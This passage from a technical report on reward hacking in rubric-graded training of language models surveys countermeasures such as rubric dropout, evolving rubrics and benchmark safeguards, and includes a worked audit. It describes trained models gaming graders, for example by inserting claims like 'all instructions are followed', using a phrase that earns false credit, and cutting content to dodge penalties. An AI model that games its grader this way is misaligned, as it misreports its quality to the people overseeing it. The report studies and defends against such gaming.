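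Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 such tasks, then had Claude Opus 5 write an answer to game each rubric. They counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, in a separate check, judged that it broke the task's rules on which claims the evidence allowed. Attacks succeeded 8% of the time against rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of the time against those by GPT-5.4-mini. The 8% may be too low, because Opus 5 also wrote the attacks and checked whether they had succeeded.

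These rates depend heavily on how the final check is done. In another test, Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores and changed only how a model checked for violations. The attack success rates under the three setups were 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. An evaluator can use such attacks to find faults in a rubric, but someone should read the answers that succeeded before treating the success rate as a measure of how easily a system could game the rubric.

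## Countermeasures against gaming and what they achieve

In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger training grader reduced false credit, but judges who didn't see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Better grading, including repeated votes, can correct wrong verdicts, but it can't add missing items to the rubric. Other remedies change which items count, add new items or take points away.

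### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* leaves a random part of the rubric out of each reward, without changing the rubric or the grader. Training otherwise runs as usual, with 16 responses to each question. After the grader has marked every item, a program randomly picks a share of the items to ignore, say half, but always keeps at least three. It calculates the rewards for all 16 responses from the same remaining items and makes a new selection at the next update.

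If each van memo had its own selection of items, one memo's reward might depend on the recommendation and another's on the page limit, and comparing the rewards would mean little. Dropout needs no extra grading, because the grader marks all the items anyway.

On average, dropout weakens every item equally. If the program ignores half the items, false credit for the mileage warning (C) counts only half the time, but so does honest credit for the recommendation (A). Any benefit must therefore come from the randomness. Suppose two memos each lead the group's average by 4 points, one through C alone and the other through four items that contribute a point each. If each item has an even chance of dropping out, both memos lead by 2 points on average. But the first leads by either 4 points or none, while the second leads by 1 to 3 points seven times out of eight. In general:

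variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Here f is the chance of dropping an item and dₖ is what item k contributes to the lead. The variance is 4 for the first memo and 1 for the second, so a trick that works on a single item gets a noisier reward than broad improvement does. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have proved it explains their results.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub. Every 20 updates, they tested the models on two other datasets, using 1,000 hard HealthBench conversations and 368 scholarly questions from ResearchQA. GPT-4o-mini, the training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, marked the same responses. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for training.

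Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap between the two graders grew from 29 points to 44. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The table gives averages for the same model over updates 400 to 600:

| Field | Items dropped | Claude's score, % | Gap between graders, points | Training reward on the full rubric, % |
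|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 98.0 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 97.8 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 97.6 |
| Science | None | 50.4 | 37.2 | 94.8 |
| Science | About 30% | 56.8 | 29.9 | 96.3 |
| Science | About 50% | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

The reward on the full rubric hardly changed in medicine and rose slightly in science, so dropout didn't just slow the training down. The training reward was also a poor guide to response quality, since the medicine run with the best responses late in training had the lowest reward.

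Dropout mainly slowed the decline. The best medical scores were almost equal (31.2% without dropout, 31.5% with half the items dropped), and the best science scores were 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it. A developer who could pay for Claude's grades every 20 updates would do better to stop an ordinary run at its peak than to train to update 600 with dropout. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell where the peak is.

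Chance may explain the medical gains. The researchers ran nearly every setting only once, but trained the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine twice with half the items dropped. Claude's score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they ranged from 2 to 7 points and appeared at every model size and both dropout rates.

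Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If a rubric has two items about the mileage risk and the program drops each with a 50% chance, both disappear only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout groups items with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from the setting that was run twice, and in the other pair of runs there, ordinary dropout won by 1.1 points.

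### Rubrics that change during training

Dropout can't reward anything the rubric leaves out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for missing items during training. Before each update, the method pairs eight of the model's current responses to a question with eight from an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted items. The method then merges duplicates, adds about eight items to the human-written ones, and calculates the reward from the combined list.

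For example, if a system starts padding its van memos with general remarks about leasing, the comparison could produce the item "Includes only points that bear on this firm's decision". One item from the actual experiment requires that a response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once on general requests and once on expert science and mathematics questions. AlpacaEval, where a model judge picks the better of two responses, tested the first version. GPQA-Diamond, the science test with an answer key, tested the second:

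| Items used in training | AlpacaEval wins, % | Wins adjusted for length, % | GPQA-Diamond, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Plus a fixed set of general items | 44.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| Plus items drawn from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| Plus items drawn from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

Adding rubric items drawn from pairwise comparisons raised the win rate by 8.6 points, but adjusting for length reduces the gain to 2.4 points. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is only 1.9 points, but a model judge's preferences can't explain it. The method requires o3-mini to make eight comparisons for every question at every update, and the extra items must also be graded.

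*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a similar approach works for a model that searches the web and writes reports. GPT-4.1 writes the starting items from search results, and these are used throughout training. At each update, it compares the responses to a question and writes positive items for useful content that the rubric doesn't cover yet. It also writes negative items for tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. To keep the list short, a program deletes added items on which all the responses score the same and keeps those whose scores vary most.

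Training without the new items gave average scores up to 2 points lower across three benchmarks, and the difference grew as training went on. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better benchmark results.

Shan and Shao warn that revising the rubric and the model together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. For example, a model that writes longer memos may prompt new items that only long memos can meet. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to preserve the rubric's intended requirements by checking revised items on altered cases as well as the original ones. Whatever the method, rewards from different stages of training are not comparable once the items change, so the developer needs a separate set of questions with a fixed rubric to measure progress.

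### Closing gaps before training starts

A developer can also look for missing or vague items in advance. Like Tkachenko and colleagues, *RubricArmor* uses deliberately bad responses that meet every item. A second model confirms that the fault is real and serious, and a third revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails an item and a reviewing model finds the other valid items intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

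Scoring with the finished rubrics identified the better of two responses in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one step. The figure was 72.8% when the model wrote sample responses without trying to exploit the rubric, so more than half of the gain came from the attempts to exploit it. Training with the finished rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

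The approach in *Chasing the Tail* concentrates on responses that already score well, because errors there do the most damage. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to:

(original probability) × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. With β = 0.2, the probability of a response that scores 0.9 rises by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 relative to one that scores 0.5. A bad response that wrongly scores near the top therefore becomes common much faster than one that wrongly scores in the middle.

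GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring responses from a pool and adds or refines rubric items to tell them apart. It then rescores the pool and repeats the comparison. For one medical question, this produced an item requiring the response to say that the patient needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

After four rounds of refining the rubrics with varied responses from strong models, the medical version of the trained model won 34.4% of comparisons with a stronger related model, up from 21.7% with the initial rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. A single round with responses from a weaker model barely improved the win rate and slightly lowered the HealthBench score. The better rubrics delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. They also require responses from several strong models for every question.

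### Items against known tricks

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. During training, the model began to insert claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader. The researchers then added two items to every rubric, one requiring a clean response without oddities such as long self-evaluations and the other requiring a complete final sentence.

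He and colleagues report that these items fully solved the problem, but their evidence is example responses, with no count of how often the tricks occurred. Such items take almost no effort to add, but they only cover tricks that somebody has already noticed. The fixed general items in the table above had mixed results for the same reason. He and colleagues also trained the grader on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728 and made it harder to fool.

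Their reward was also strict, giving a response 1 if it met every item and 0 otherwise, so padding couldn't make up for a missing item. The strict reward led to a score of 58.1% on their benchmark, compared with 53.6% for a reward equal to the share of items met. However, the benchmark also counts only responses that meet every item, so the comparison favours the strict reward.

### How a system can game a penalty

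Penalties for length or error, meant to discourage long, careless responses, have worked poorly so far. Li and colleagues got a lower HealthBench score with penalty items than without them, and Gunjal and colleagues found no difference.

One problem with penalties is that a system can often avoid them by saying less. Suppose a van memo includes the sentence "At 11,000 miles a year, you have 1,000 miles to spare", which is useful and correct but which no item rewards. If the grader mistakes it for an invented fact (item E) in 10% of memos, the sentence lowers the score by 0.5 points on average, and training will tend to remove it. A penalty for every extra word would also tend to remove explanations that no item requires.

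How a penalty counts errors also affects how a system can game it. Suppose a memo makes ten claims, two of them wrong. If the penalty depends on the number of errors, the system can halve it by cutting the memo to five claims, one of them wrong, which also removes four correct ones. If the penalty depends on the share of claims that are wrong, the system can add ten trivial truths, which lowers the share from 20% to 10% without fixing anything. Either way, a vague statement such as "purchase costs may vary" is safer than a figure.

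A rubric with a penalty therefore also needs presence items for the content that must stay. Length penalties do less harm if they apply only beyond a reasonable limit, as in the one-page item. During training, the developer should track the number of specific claims and the share of vague or empty answers. If penalties and specific claims are both falling, the system may only be learning to avoid penalties by claiming less.

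### Remedies tested only against model judges

*Rubric Dropout* and *Chasing the Tail* used only other models to judge the responses of the models they trained. *DR Tulu* also used model graders to compare fixed and changing rubrics, and *MetaRubric* used a panel of three stronger models. Where these experiments used HealthBench, physicians had written the rubric items, but models still judged whether the responses met them. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. The researchers did this so that the writer and the judge would share preferences, but a higher win rate may then mean only that the trained model's responses suit GPT-4.1.

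Some results have other support. Besides the gain on GPQA-Diamond, Rezaei and colleagues report a rise from 79.9% to 80.5% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. The pairs in the *RubricArmor* test came with labels for the better response, but these labels test only the rubrics, not the models trained on them. He and colleagues compared their grader with human verdicts, but they did not check the effect of their two added items that way. None of these checks shows whether people prefer the trained model's responses, so a developer who adopts a remedy should test that.

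### Safeguards for published benchmarks

Benchmark organizers can't control how others train their systems, but they can make the score harder to game. The simplest protection is to hide the rubrics, because the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a model that sees the items can score far higher. Developers who can submit as often as they like can still work out the hidden items. If they add a mileage warning to the van memo and the score rises by 0.20, they have discovered item C and its weight. Organizers should therefore also limit submissions and report only averages over many tasks.

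Regularly replacing some of a rubric's items makes leaked copies less useful, but it can also change the difficulty. To measure the change, the organizers can grade the same saved responses with both versions. If the responses average 0.70 on the old version and 0.64 on the new one, a new system that scores 0.70 on the new version has probably done better than one that scored 0.70 on the old version.

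A second grader from another model family can reveal gains that depend on one grader's mistakes, and running it on only a sample keeps the cost down. But graders from different families can make the same mistakes, and a second grader that uses the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. To find those omissions, people need to compare whole responses without the rubric, at least whenever a new system gets the top score.

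Keeping rubrics secret also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. Other researchers could read HealthBench's rubrics, which is how they found the item that takes away 8 points for good advice. If the rubrics are hidden, a developer cannot dispute such an item, and the public has to trust the organizers, who may sell a competing system.

A benchmark that no outsider can examine is hard to trust, but publishing all of it makes gaming easier. A reasonable compromise is to publish the grader's instructions and the full rubrics for perhaps a fifth of the tasks, chosen at random, which gives up only some protection. Independent experts can inspect the rest in confidence, and the organizers can publish old items when they replace them. If most systems score about the same on the public and hidden tasks but one scores 0.85 on the public tasks and 0.70 on the hidden ones, its developer has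 probably trained on the public rubrics.

### An audit of the van memos

Suppose a company trains its memo-writing system on rubric scores. It tests the system on 200 lease-or-buy requests kept out of training, each with a six-item rubric weighted like the one for the van. The average score rises from 0.60 to 0.85, or from 12 to 17 points out of 20.

The auditor first grades the old memos again with the current grader, rubrics and weights. If they now scored 0.66, then 0.06 of the rise would come from a change in the measurement. Here they score 0.60 again, so the auditor breaks the rise down by item:

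| Item | Met before, % | Met after, % | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right recommendation | 70 | 80 | 0.80 |
| B1: correct lease cost | 80 | 95 | 0.45 |
| B2: correct purchase cost | 60 | 90 | 0.90 |
| C: mileage limit as a risk | 50 | 95 | 1.80 |
| D: fits on one page | 85 | 90 | 0.10 |
| E: invented fact (penalty) | 30 | 11 | 0.95 |

C accounts for 36% of the gain. This could be real progress, but it is large enough for the auditor to check. A second grader from another company then marks all 400 memos. It agrees with the first on most items but credits C in only 60% of the new memos, which suggests that the system has found a weakness in the first grader. Agreement on C would have been reassuring but not conclusive.

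Next, people mark a random 100 memos from each version without knowing which version each came from. They confirm the other figures but find that only 55% of the new memos meet C. The grader's 95% is 40 points too high, which adds 0.40 × 4/20 = 0.08 to the score. The corrected score is 0.77, and about a third of the rise was false credit. With 100 new memos, this correction is uncertain by about 0.02 either way.

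Many of the disputed memos contain the phrase "usage terms apply". The auditor deletes the phrase and has the first grader mark the memos again. If C usually changes from met to unmet, the grader was giving credit for the phrase. If not, the grader is reacting to something else, and the auditor has to keep looking.

Finally, owners of small firms compare 100 pairs of old and new memos without seeing the rubric. Together with the human verdicts, their choices show what kind of fault the company has:

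| Do people confirm the gains on the items? | Do owners prefer the new memos? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The system has improved |
| No | Yes | The system has improved, but the grader exaggerates how much |
| Yes | No | The rubric lacks something that owners care about |
| No | No | The grader makes mistakes, and the rubric may also be incomplete |

The owners prefer the new memo in 48 of 100 pairs (95% interval roughly 38% to 58%). This gives no sign of an improvement, even though the corrected score rose by 0.17. Several owners explain that the new memos list both costs without pointing out which option is cheaper. The rubric is therefore incomplete, and the grader also makes mistakes with C.

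The company rewords item C so that a mention of "usage terms" doesn't count, and adds an item that requires the memo to give the lower cost as a reason. It searches the training records for the point where the phrase began to spread and restarts training from a version saved before then. The next audit needs new requests, because the company has fitted the rubric to the faults it found in these memos.
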